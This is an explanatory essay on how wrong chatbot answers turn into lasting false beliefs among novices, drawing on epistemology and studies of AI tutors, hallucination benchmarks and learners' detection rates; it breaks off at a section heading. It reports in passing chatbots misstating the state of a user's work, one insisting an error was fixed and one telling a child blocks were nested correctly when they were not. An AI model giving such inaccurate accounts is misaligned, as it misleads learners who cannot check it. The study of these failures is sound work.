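# How rare AI errors become lasting false beliefs in people who cannot check them

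## The path from a wrong answer to a lasting false belief

People now ask chatbots many of the questions they once took to a teacher, a doctor or a reference book. The best chatbots are right most of the time, but when they are wrong, the answer usually reads much like a right one. Someone who knows the subject may catch the mistake, but someone who asked because they don't know it often can't, and may be left with a lasting false belief. How much harm this does depends on how accurate the system is, how people read its answers, what they remember, and whether anything later corrects them.

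Suppose a first-term sociology student in a compulsory statistics course asks a chatbot tutor what an ordinal variable is. The correct answer is a variable whose categories have an order, such as a rating of poor, fair or good. A nominal variable has categories with no order, such as country of birth. The tutor's answer mixes up the two, describing an ordinal variable as a set of labels with no ranking. The explanation is clear and includes an example, so the student sees nothing odd and copies the definition into their notes. Some weeks later the course reaches Spearman's correlation coefficient, which compares ranks to measure how closely two variables are related. The student believes an ordinal variable has no ranks to compare, so the method seems either senseless or like an arbitrary rule to memorise.

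The student is invented, but in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) found the same confusion in feedback that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote for students taking a mock statistics exam in Munich in early 2024. That model is now several generations old, but AI models still make brief, plausible errors on points where a beginner has no earlier view that would conflict with them. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) put learners in much the same position, with access to reading materials and the internet.

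### Five steps, and the terms for them

Five steps lead from the tutor's answer to the trouble with Spearman. The system produces a wrong answer, the user does not notice the error, the user believes the answer, the user remembers it, and nothing later corrects the belief.

The *error rate* belongs to the first step and is the share of answers that are wrong. It means little unless the reader knows what is being counted. A long answer may contain a dozen claims, one of them false. This counts as one wrong answer if the unit is the answer, but as one error and eleven correct claims if the unit is the claim. A rate per question attempted also leaves out the questions that a system declined. This divides the same number of wrong answers by a smaller total, so a system that often declines has a higher error rate per question attempted than per question asked.

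The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the user notices are wrong. A user can notice an error without knowing the right answer. For example, a student who thinks "that can't be right" and checks the textbook has detected the error, even if they don't yet know what an ordinal variable is.

People don't always believe a wrong answer, even when they miss the error. They may skim the answer, lose interest, or paste it into a form without taking it in. The *adoption rate* is the share of unnoticed wrong answers that the user comes to believe. It excludes errors the user noticed, so the two rates don't count the same avoided false belief twice.

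*Belief lifetime* is the average time a false belief lasts before the person forgets it or something corrects it. Individual lifetimes vary a lot because some false beliefs have more of a person's other beliefs depending on them. If the tutor had given the wrong year for the invention of Spearman's coefficient, the student would have held one isolated false belief, probably not for long. The wrong definition of an ordinal variable can also affect the student's beliefs about which methods suit which data. A false belief that becomes part of how a person understands a subject, as this one could, is a *misconception*.

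A belief counts here as ended whether the student forgets it or corrects it. Forgetting happens on its own, but correction needs a prompt, such as a marked exam, a classmate's remark or a second answer that contradicts the first, and the student has to connect it with the old belief. A student who loses a mark on a Spearman question may conclude that they are bad at correlation and never trace the problem back to a definition.

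The harm from a tutor's errors depends on its accuracy, but also on how often users catch its mistakes. Other things equal, a tutor that makes fewer mistakes will leave fewer false beliefs. But if users become less critical of its answers because it is so often right, they will catch a smaller share of its mistakes, and some of the gain will be lost, though how much would have to be measured.

People who keep online services running use the term *error budget* for the number or rate of errors a service may make over a period before they must change something, for instance by halting new releases until the service is stable again. Setting an error budget means accepting that some failure is unavoidable and deciding how much is tolerable.

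### Why "cannot check" depends on the subject

A *novice* is a user who lacks the knowledge to judge whether an answer on a given subject is right, whatever they know about other subjects. The sociology student is a novice about variable types but may be able to catch a false statement about Max Weber. A statistics lecturer would spot the wrong definition at once but might accept an equally bad answer about tenancy law.

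Philosophers who write about expertise tend to define it in the same relative way. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) adopts a definition of authority that is relative to a person, domain, time and goal. Time matters for students because they are supposed to stop being novices. A student who accepts a wrong answer in October might find it absurd by March, unless it has shaped what they learned in between.

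Even scientists cannot check much of the work they rely on, so the difficulty is not a lack of intelligence. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, many of whom, Hardwig reports, would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. All were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might call for. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built and maintained the equipment. Each author is a layperson about most of what the paper depends on. Hardwig concludes that experts are experts partly because they so often take the layperson's role within their own field.

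Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes the novice as someone who has no opinions in the domain, or too little confidence in them to use them in judging an expert. But plenty of chatbot users half-remember a statistics course, or hold a firm and mistaken view, and wrongly feel able to judge an answer. They are still novices in the sense that matters for false beliefs, and arguably worse off than Goldman's, because an answer that agrees with their mistake will seem to them to have passed a check.

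### Whether it is reasonable to believe the tutor

Hardwig's argument makes it harder to fault the student for not being more careful. He considers a person, B, who has no evidence for a claim but has good reasons to believe that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. B's reasons are evidence that A knows the subject, not evidence for the claim itself. B has not carried out the inquiry, may never be able to, cannot weigh A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig still holds that B's belief is rational. Otherwise, he argues, a very large share of the beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and that share would grow as the society learned more. He finds the opposing ideal in Kant's maxim that one should think for oneself, and he thinks people who applied it across the board would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

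Two of his admissions apply to chatbots. First, he thinks a layperson who asks the right questions can expose a few quacks, "but only the more obvious ones"; confirming a suspicion about a doctor would generally require knowing what doctors know. The layperson can ask other doctors, but that means depending on them as well. Second, he grants that B can have good reasons to believe something false. So the student who accepts the wrong definition from a tutor that is nearly always right may have reasoned well.

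For a novice, knowing which answer to check is often harder than checking it. Unlike Hardwig's layperson, who could not check, the student had a textbook on the desk and could have looked up the definition of an ordinal variable in a minute. Many other chatbot errors are also easy to check. But nothing about this answer set it apart from the many correct ones before it, so nothing about it prompted the student to check. Looking up every answer would work, but the tutor would lose most of its usefulness.

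Another objection is that Hardwig wrote about people. In his account, A has done the inquiry, and a sound chain of trust must end with someone who holds the evidence. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models discourse but not the world that discourse is about. That description of language models is disputed, and his examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. The student does not need to settle whether a chatbot can be an authority, because a good record can justify relying on a tool. Magnus himself believes a shop's website when it lists an item as out of stock, although the website has conducted no inquiry. But a chatbot's user can no longer follow the chain of trust, because an invented definition looks the same as a correct one that came from somebody who knew.

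### Goldman's cues, applied to a chatbot

Goldman thought Hardwig was too pessimistic. He argued that trust in experts need not be blind, because a layperson who can't judge the subject can still have evidence about the expert. He considered a novice deciding which of two disagreeing experts to believe, and listed five sources of evidence: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track record. A chatbot user has some of these, mostly in a weaker form.

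A chatbot will explain itself for as long as anyone likes, but Goldman doubts that a novice can often use an expert's arguments directly, because the premises are usually *esoteric*, meaning that the novice is in no position to tell whether they are true. He puts more hope in watching a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other cannot, that is some sign of who knows more. The student with a tutor has only one source, so there is no debate to watch. The student is left to judge the tutor's manner, and Goldman already thought quickness and smoothness were poor guides, because a witness can be coached to show both. Magnus adds that among people, fluency in a field's language at least tends to go with knowledge of the field, because they usually pick up both together, but that this connection doesn't hold for chatbots.

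Agreement is easy to obtain and hard to interpret. The student can put the same question to a second chatbot. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory when a second opinion adds anything. Let X and Y be two sources and H the claim they both assert. Y's agreement gives further support to H only if

P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) > P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false).

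In words, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. A guru's devoted followers fail this test, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Two chatbots are probably not as bad as that, but developers train them on much the same text, so a confusion common in that text could turn up in both. Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one. That seems too strong for questions on which the systems make different errors, but a novice cannot tell which questions those are.

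Companies publish their models' scores on professional exams. These scores are a credential of sorts and are informative about the average answer, but they come without the safeguards that support a human teacher's credentials. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) points out that students use AI systems to judge whether they have understood something, although these systems lack the appeals and reviews of an ordinary assessment. The setting can also make an AI tutor seem more trustworthy. The Munich students used theirs in a university course whose lecturers had supplied the correct solutions, and Herklotz and colleagues suspect that students are not used to expecting false information in a classroom.

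Of the cues people use to judge human experts, interest and bias may be the one that transfers worst to AI. Goldman considers bias one of the easier things for a novice to find out about an expert, and Hardwig considers it the main ground on which a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer. To use this cue, the listener looks for a motive to mislead. A chatbot's maker has commercial interests, and a user might well discount the chatbot's answers about the maker's own products. But nobody gains from telling a student that ordinal variables have no order, so there is no motive for the student to find.

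That leaves track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use it, he argues, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may be one that anyone can check later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anybody in the street there will be able to see whether there is one on the day. Similarly, a person who could never have said what was wrong with the air conditioning can tell that it now works. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must know something, and the novice can establish this without becoming an expert.

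Regular chatbot users build up a long record of this sort, such as a recipe that worked or a formula that gave a sensible total. But the record is biased because it leaves out the errors they never noticed, so the more of a system's errors stay hidden, the better its record looks to them. The student who was given the wrong definition of an ordinal variable, for example, remembered it as another helpful answer.

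Magnus observes that when an ordinary source is right about what a reader already knows, the reader has reason to trust it on the rest, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ended exactly where the reader's does. He doubts that this holds for chatbots, whose reliability on one topic may indicate little about their reliability on the next. Newer systems are much more accurate than the one he tested, so the inference is safer on average, but it still doesn't help a reader identify the rare answer that is wrong.

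### Errors that show themselves and errors that stay hidden

When a website goes down, everyone who tries to use it knows. When a program crashes, the person running it gets an error message, even if they can't read code. Users can notice failures like these without knowing anything about the subject.

Error messages do not always reveal what is wrong. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a beginner who gave a chatbot an error message and got back correct code, but copied only part of it and missed the line with the fix. The same message, which the student could not understand, came up again. The student repeatedly told the chatbot that the error was still there, and the chatbot kept saying it was resolved. This student was still better off than the one with the statistics tutor, because they knew they had a problem. A program can also run smoothly and compute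 the wrong average, which gives the student no more warning than a wrong definition does.

Herklotz and colleagues make a similar distinction between errors in their statistics feedback. Most students should spot some mistakes, such as feedback that rejected an answer of 0.30 euros because the model solution was written as 30 cents. These mistakes cause frustration and waste time, and could still mislead a student who was already unsure of the answer. The researchers expect more lasting damage from well-phrased but wrong explanations that "silently" introduce incorrect concepts. They suggest that an error a student confidently notices could even help, by making the student think harder about the question.

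Goldman's eclipse example suggests that a claim someone cannot check now can become checkable later. Some errors surface when an exam has a question on ordinal variables, or when a colleague asks why the analysis ignored the order of the categories. Other errors are never tested. A wrong account of why a war began, or of what a medicine does in the body, may have no consequence that the believer could trace to it.

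The same difference affects whoever runs the service. An engineer with an error budget for outages can count them because monitoring software records each one. A wrong definition triggers no alert, and users can report only the mistakes they notice. The engineer therefore can't tell from a short list of complaints whether the tutor is seldom wrong or its users seldom notice.

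## How often current AI systems are wrong, and on what

Complaints are a poor guide to how often a system is wrong, so researchers test it with questions whose answers they already know. Recent error rates range from 0% to well over 50%, sometimes for models of the same generation. Much of that variation comes from the choice of questions, and much of the rest from what researchers count as an error and what total they divide the errors by.

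### Easy questions and everyday searches

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that most people find easy. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants of one task and ran them repeatedly on 18 models.

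The two main scores are *pass@1*, the share of single attempts that are right, and *family pass^4*, the share of families in which the model gets every variant right on every repeat. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on the first but averaged 85.8% on the second. So models that are wrong on about 3% of single attempts make at least one error in about one family in seven.

The same five scored 100% on a looser measure, which gives credit for success on any of several attempts. They could do these tasks, but not every time. A user who gets a right answer from a chatbot therefore can't assume that the next person to ask the same question will get one too.

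Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, so these percentages exclude the easy questions that all five reliably get right. Visual tasks produced 73% of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped far less on those than on text. A student who types a question about statistics will probably get a correct answer more often than one who uploads a photo of a crowded graph.

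Many people see Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The start-up Oumi tested them for The New York Times on 4,326 searches, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to a newer model.

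Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully supported the answers. They did not for 37% of the right answers in October and 56% in February. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means the share of all answers that were both right and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%, even though accuracy rose.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains mistakes and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection has some merit, since OpenAI chose questions that at least one model had failed. Oumi also used its own AI model to check the answers, and Google's summaries can change between identical searches made seconds apart. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* applied the February error rate to Google's more than 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate is probably much too high, because it assumes that every search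 produces an AI summary and that every query is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

As The Decoder points out, nobody compared the summaries with what people would have found by ordinary searching. One AI Overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. It had drawn on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed with each other, and a person reading the same pages could easily have made the same mistake. Without a comparison to ordinary searching, the 9% measures how often the summaries were wrong on these questions, but not how many false beliefs they added.

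### What a "hallucination rate" counts

*Hallucination* is the usual term for a plausible but false or unsupported statement by a language model. Researchers define the hallucination rate in several ways, some so different that the resulting numbers are hardly comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model may decline a question without penalty. The hallucination rate is

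wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right. It is the share of those questions on which the model gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but because the formula leaves out right answers, this does not mean that 4% of its answers are wrong.

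Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy, the share of all questions it got right, and a net score, which adds points for right answers and subtracts them for wrong ones. Any two of the three figures are enough to estimate how many of every 100 questions a model got right or wrong. The table gives these estimates for two models on the current version of the benchmark and two on the original, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) described in *AA-Omniscience*. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so only results from the same version can be compared.

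| Model (version of the test) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 56% | 81% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 58% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% | 11% |

The two older models show how a single figure can mislead. Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, and it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, because it declined most questions. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. The hallucination rate doesn't measure wrong answers per question asked, which is needed to estimate how many false beliefs a system might cause, or wrong answers per question attempted, which a user needs to judge an answer on the screen.

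The questions are deliberately hard, so these figures don't estimate how often the models are wrong in ordinary use. They do show a real difference between the two 2026 models. Claude Fable 5.1 got more questions right than the other, but also gave over four times as many wrong answers.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, define "hallucination rate" differently. They held three-turn conversations with models, starting from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. Outside programming, the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. A claim fails if the cited source doesn't exist, is cited with the wrong details, or doesn't support what the model attributes to it. The best system they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination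 rate of about 30%, compared with 60% without web search.

That model is now about a year old. The 30% is not the share of its claims that were false. On the research questions, with web search, the citation was faulty for 7% of claims, and the source didn't support the content for 29.5%. Some of those unsupported claims may be true, with a wrong or inadequate source attached. For programming, Fan and colleagues counted whole responses, so one call to a nonexistent function was enough to fail a long piece of code. Their overall figure averages the four subjects, so it mixes a rate per claim with a rate per response.

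Journalists and campaigners also sometimes get the denominator wrong. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the midterm elections at addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, 48% named no congressional district, and 22% of those that did name one got it wrong, so about 11 in every 100 guides gave a wrong district. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) ran under the words "A nearly 48-percent error rate", which counts the missing answers as wrong ones. A voter whose guide names no district knows that something is missing and has not acquired a false belief about which district they live in.

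A chatbot's error rate depends on whether it is calculated over all questions or only those the chatbot answers. Schaul and Duncan found that ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually didn't name a district. Their advantage might shrink or disappear if the rate were calculated only over answers that named one.

### Where the errors cluster

An average error rate can hide large differences between subjects. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 models without web access hallucinated only about 1% of the time on LongFact, an older test of well-documented topics. On their own test, GPT-5's rate was 72%. Part of the gap comes from their strict rule about citations, but they also chose questions that depend on obscure details.

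In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about works of art and research papers, some real but little known and others invented. The models were more likely to guess about the obscure real works and to decline questions about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a real work leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile but too few to make it reliable.

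This is fairly good news for beginners, because most of what they ask about, such as the definition of an ordinal variable, is in every textbook. They run into more trouble with questions whose answers depend on the date, the place or their own work.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested leading chatbots on rules that depend on date and place. Its staff asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and published the results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. A reader in Scotland who receives the English rule has no reason to notice the error, since the rule exists and may be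 explained well.

American elections show the same pattern. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports two rounds of testing on questions voters ask, such as how to register. In autumn 2025, 6.9% of Google's AI responses and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in 402 responses. The Post's 22%, from later that year, is consistent with these results because the questions were different. States United asked mostly about statewide rules, while the Post's reporters needed the chatbots to place a single address inside a boundary. When States United asked for the nearest polling place, which also depends on the address, ChatGPT usually mentioned the state's election website.

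In the same error-free round, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its responses about who was running for governor. States United recorded these responses as incomplete and did not count them as errors. But a voter who assumes such a list is complete will believe something false about the race, even though every name on it is correct.

Questions about a learner's own work are also hard because the system has to judge what the learner has done. Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, studied 23 German schoolchildren who were learning Scratch, a language in which children build programs from coloured blocks. The children talked to a tutor that could see their screens and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. In 603 of the tutor's turns, the child's program had a mistake to deal with, and the tutor missed it in 61.5%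 of those turns. In one case it told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't.

The 61.5% is a share of turns, not of the children's mistakes. If the tutor overlooked a mistake in five turns and caught it in the sixth, that counts as five misses and one success. Separately, the tutor made factual errors of its own in 17% of all 1,170 turns about the tasks.

Before the lessons, one of the researchers tested the tutor on mistakes planted in sample programs, describing the problem clearly in a quiet room. The tutor made factual errors at nearly the same rate, 15%, but missed the planted mistake in 16% of the relevant turns. With the children, who gave short answers and often interrupted, it missed mistakes about four times as often. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't determine whether the cause was the children's speech, the screen images or something else. But if the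 way people ask affects the error rate, tests with questions written by experts will make systems look more accurate than they are for beginners.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 10,000 people each ask a chatbot one of 100 equally popular questions, and 1% of the answers are wrong. If the errors are *random*, the chatbot gets each question wrong one time in a hundred, so about 100 people receive a wrong answer, roughly one for each question. The chatbot may instead make a *shared error*, answering 99 of the questions correctly every time and giving the same wrong answer to everyone who asks the last one, which is again about 100 people.

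A student who asks again or compares answers with a classmate has a good chance of exposing a random error, because the second answer will usually be right. If the error is shared, the second answer repeats it and makes the first look more trustworthy. But someone who finds a shared error can often trace it to a cause and correct it for everyone, while a random error may not recur when someone investigates it.

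Current systems make both random errors and errors that they repeat to different users. The five best models in *Humanity's First Exam* made at least some random errors, since another attempt could succeed where one had failed. Full Fact's title refers to answers that changed from one day to the next. Schaul and Duncan traced a repeatable error, ChatGPT's wrong congressional district for Burke County, Georgia, to a small website that labels much of its content as AI-generated. ChatGPT had cited the site and would presumably have given other residents of the county the same wrong answer until the owner fixed the page.

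Models from different companies can also make the same error. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search and run code, on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. On a problem about a four-dimensional spacetime, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 both used formulas from a related paper that hold only in five dimensions. Without web access, those two and a third model, from DeepSeek, all calculated lengths where the problem called for areas. A beginner who took the three models' agreement as confirmation would have been wrong, as Goldman's test for a second opinion would predict.

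Errors can also spread within a single conversation. In Fan and colleagues' test, between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a model's first reply reappeared in later ones. On a linked set of the physics problems, GLM made a sign error near the start that carried through to the problems that followed. In such cases, a student who accepts the first wrong answer will find the later ones consistent with it.

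### From one answer to many

A low error rate is less reassuring for someone who asks a lot of questions. Let *p* be the error rate per answer and *n* the number of questions. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance that all *n* answers are right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one wrong answer is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

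At an error rate of 1%, the chance of getting at least one wrong answer reaches 50% after 69 questions, or two weeks for someone who asks five a day. It is 63% after 100 questions and 95% after 300. At an error rate of 0.1%, it takes 693 questions to reach 50%, or between four and five months at the same pace. At 9%, the rate Oumi measured for AI Overviews in February, it takes eight questions.

The formula also converts an error rate per claim into an error rate per response. In one sample that Fan and colleagues examined, ten long responses contained about 120 separate claims, an average of 12 each. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 11% of responses of that length contain at least one wrong claim, so a company could truthfully advertise an error rate of either 1% or 11%.

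*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 900 real conversations with chatbots that instructors in higher education had set up for their students and colleagues. An AI model calibrated against human judgements found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. A typical conversation had seven messages, three or four of them from the chatbot, so if errors were independent, roughly 3% of the chatbot's messages would contain one. This conversion is only approximate, because some conversations were much longer and one error tends to be followed by others.

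Clustering also changes how many users receive a wrong answer. Imagine that nine users in ten ask about subjects on which a system is wrong 0.1% of the time, while the tenth asks about subjects on which it is wrong 9.1% of the time. The average error rate is still 1%. But after 69 questions each, only about 16% of users have received a wrong answer, compared with 50% if everyone had faced the same risk. The total number of wrong answers is the same, but the users asking about the error-prone subjects have received about six each, and most of the others none. If people's questions cluster like this, the figure of 69, which assumes equal risk, overstates how many users have received a wrong answer and understates how many those users have received.

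### Mistakes in the answer key

To measure an error rate of 1%, researchers need an answer key that is wrong less than 1% of the time, which has become difficult to produce. About 3% of the items in SimpleQA are faulty, according to an estimate by its makers that Fan and colleagues cite, so a system that never made a mistake would score about 97%. Mistakes in the key could also account for as much as a third of the 9% error rate that Oumi measured for AI Overviews in February, so Google's objection on this point also had some merit.

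Errors in an answer key distort measured error rates more as systems improve. Suppose 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, and a system's real error rate is 1%. If the two kinds of mistake are independent and never match, researchers will mark about 4% of the system's answers wrong, and about three quarters of those will be right answers marked against a wrong key. If the developer then cuts the real error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the measured rate falls only from about 4.0% to 3.1%.

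Chandra and colleagues tested AI agents on 50 physics problems, a typical one of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49, though the researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the physicists' own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The unsolved problem asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. No agent solved it, and the researchers concede that the intended solution involves some play on the wording of the question. They ran each agent only once, and 50 problems are far too few to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 1%.

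Using an AI model as the judge adds another source of mistakes. Fan and colleagues compared their AI judge with two human annotators on whether sources supported the claims attributed to them. The AI judge agreed with the humans' joint verdict 88% of the time, while the two humans had agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. That level of agreement is enough to distinguish a system that fails on 30% of claims from one that fails on 60%, but not to establish a failure rate of 1%, because even the humans disagreed far more often than that.

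Researchers can recheck the cases where a system and the answer key disagree, as Chandra and colleagues did, but that won't catch mistakes the two share. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to work out their solutions. If one of those tools led a physicist to the same wrong result that an agent later produced, the answers would have matched, and the researchers would have counted the agent's answer as right.

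## Why beginners do not notice wrong answers

Unlike researchers measuring an error rate, learners have no answer key. They must judge an answer from the answer itself and whatever else they know or look up. In experiments, detection rates have ranged from roughly 15% to over 90%, depending on how much people know, what the error contradicts and how strongly they expect to find one. People look less hard for errors they seldom meet, so they are more likely to miss an error when the system is usually accurate.

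### Planted errors in a statistics course

The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and put it in an online course similar to those on Coursera. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help. For some participants, the chatbot's answers contained factual errors that the researchers had written in advance about the topic the learner was studying.

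These learners had more support than most chatbot users. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), they had an online textbook, search engines and a report button under every response. The researchers asked them to report anything wrong and offered a small bonus for it. Even so, a learner had only about a 15% chance of correctly reporting an error.

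Learners who encountered the chatbot's errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, on average. Learners whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right. Undetected errors also lowered learners' *self-efficacy*, their belief in their ability to do the work. Presumably some of them could not reconcile the exercises with what the chatbot had taught them, and blamed themselves.

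In surveys and interviews, some learners said they checked an answer only if it seemed to conflict with what they already knew. That works only for someone who already knows the subject fairly well. Others, especially those new to a topic, assumed the chatbot knew better than they did. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often.

People who had used chatbots less, and people whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered practice scores most among learners with less prior knowledge of statistics and among women. Because these are different groups, a low reporting rate is not enough to identify the learners whose scores drop most.

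### From reports to detection

The 15% figure covers only reported errors, and some learners may have noticed an error without pressing the button. The practice scores allow a rough estimate of how many noticed. If those who noticed an error averaged about 63%, like the comparison group, and everyone who missed one got the problem wrong, then 44% of learners must have noticed to produce the overall average of about 27.5% (27.5 / 63). The share would be lower if some who missed the error solved the problem anyway, and higher if some who noticed it still couldn't find the right answer. The detection rate seems likely to be between 15% and 50%.

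Li and colleagues call their setting quasi-experimental, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups purely at random. They used a statistical model to account for this, and a gap of at least 30 percentage points would be hard to explain by differences between the groups.

However, the size of that gap is a poor guide to how much harm an ordinary chatbot error does, because the researchers aimed each error at the topic the problems tested, whereas many everyday errors concern things the learner won't need that day. The detection rate in everyday use could be higher than the study's, since real mistakes may be cruder than ones a researcher designs and so easier to spot, or lower, since nobody pays ordinary users to look for them.

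### Errors that nobody planted

Maus, Tschisgale and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Evaluating a Large Language Model-Based Automated Feedback System*, studied errors that a model made on its own. Their system gave secondary-school students entering the German Physics Olympiad feedback on their solutions to practice problems. It used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the researchers gave it the concepts, formulas and steps that each solution needed. Two of the researchers checked 64 pieces of feedback and found errors in 13, ranging from calculation slips to wrong physical concepts.

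The students rated how factually correct each piece of feedback seemed, on a scale from 1 to 5. Correct feedback averaged 4.4 and incorrect feedback 4.3. With only 13 incorrect pieces, the researchers could easily have missed a real difference of half a point, but the students' written comments also suggest that they rarely noticed errors, since only two comments mentioned one.

One student solved a problem correctly using axes drawn in an unusual direction, but the system rejected the solution. The student gave the feedback the lowest rating and explained why the solution was right. This error contradicted something the student had already worked out, so it was much easier to notice than a false statement about an unfamiliar concept would have been. Most students who received wrong feedback gave no sign of noticing, even though they had entered a physics competition and were not typical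 beginners.

Lack of effort does not fully explain why people miss errors, as an exercise at King's Business School in London shows. Dang and Nguyen, in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, gave 211 second-year students an AI-generated answer to evaluate as part of an assessment, and only 20% identified the factual error in it. The students were taking a compulsory course in econometrics, the statistics of economic data, and Dang and Nguyen write in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* that they had ample resources and a stake in getting it right. According to Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?*, the question counted for 15% of the assessment grade, and the instructions were to judge the econometrics and ignore the style.

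The answer came from ChatGPT 3.5, which is long out of date, but the exercise tested the students more than the model. More students would no doubt have caught a more glaring error. Still, most of them missed this one, even though they knew they had to examine the answer and could earn marks for doing it well.

### Obvious and silent errors

GPT-4's feedback on the Munich mock exam contained both the obvious and the silent errors that Herklotz and colleagues distinguish. Of 2,389 pieces of feedback, 167 (7%) contained an error, or between two and three on average for each of the 70 students.

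The most frequent error, in 34 pieces of feedback, was working out quartiles from the wrong table. A student could catch this by looking back at the exercise, because the numbers don't match. In another 30, GPT-4 mistook a variable that recorded only whether a household had children for the number of children. The exercise contained the correct definition, but a student also had to see why the difference mattered for the regression. In 14 more, the feedback showed one formula for chi-squared, a statistic calculated from a table of counts, but explained the steps of another. Both methods are valid, so a student who checked either one would have found nothing wrong with it.

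Eight explanations confused ordinal with nominal variables. Nothing in the exercise contradicts such an explanation, and a student who doesn't know the definition can't catch the mistake by redoing a calculation. These errors were a small part of the total, so an overall error rate gives little idea of how many errors a tutor makes that show the student no sign of a problem.

The errors also fell mostly on the students least able to catch them. GPT-4 made a mistake in about 11% of its feedback on wrong answers, but in under 3% of its feedback on right ones. Students who answered correctly can compare bad feedback with their own answer, as the physics student with the unusual axes did, but those who answered wrongly expect a correction and are likely to accept the one they get.

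Herklotz and colleagues judged which errors students would notice but did not test this. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as rather or very useful. The respondents may have missed the errors, or they may have noticed some and thought the rest of the feedback made up for them.

### Students who caught nine errors in ten

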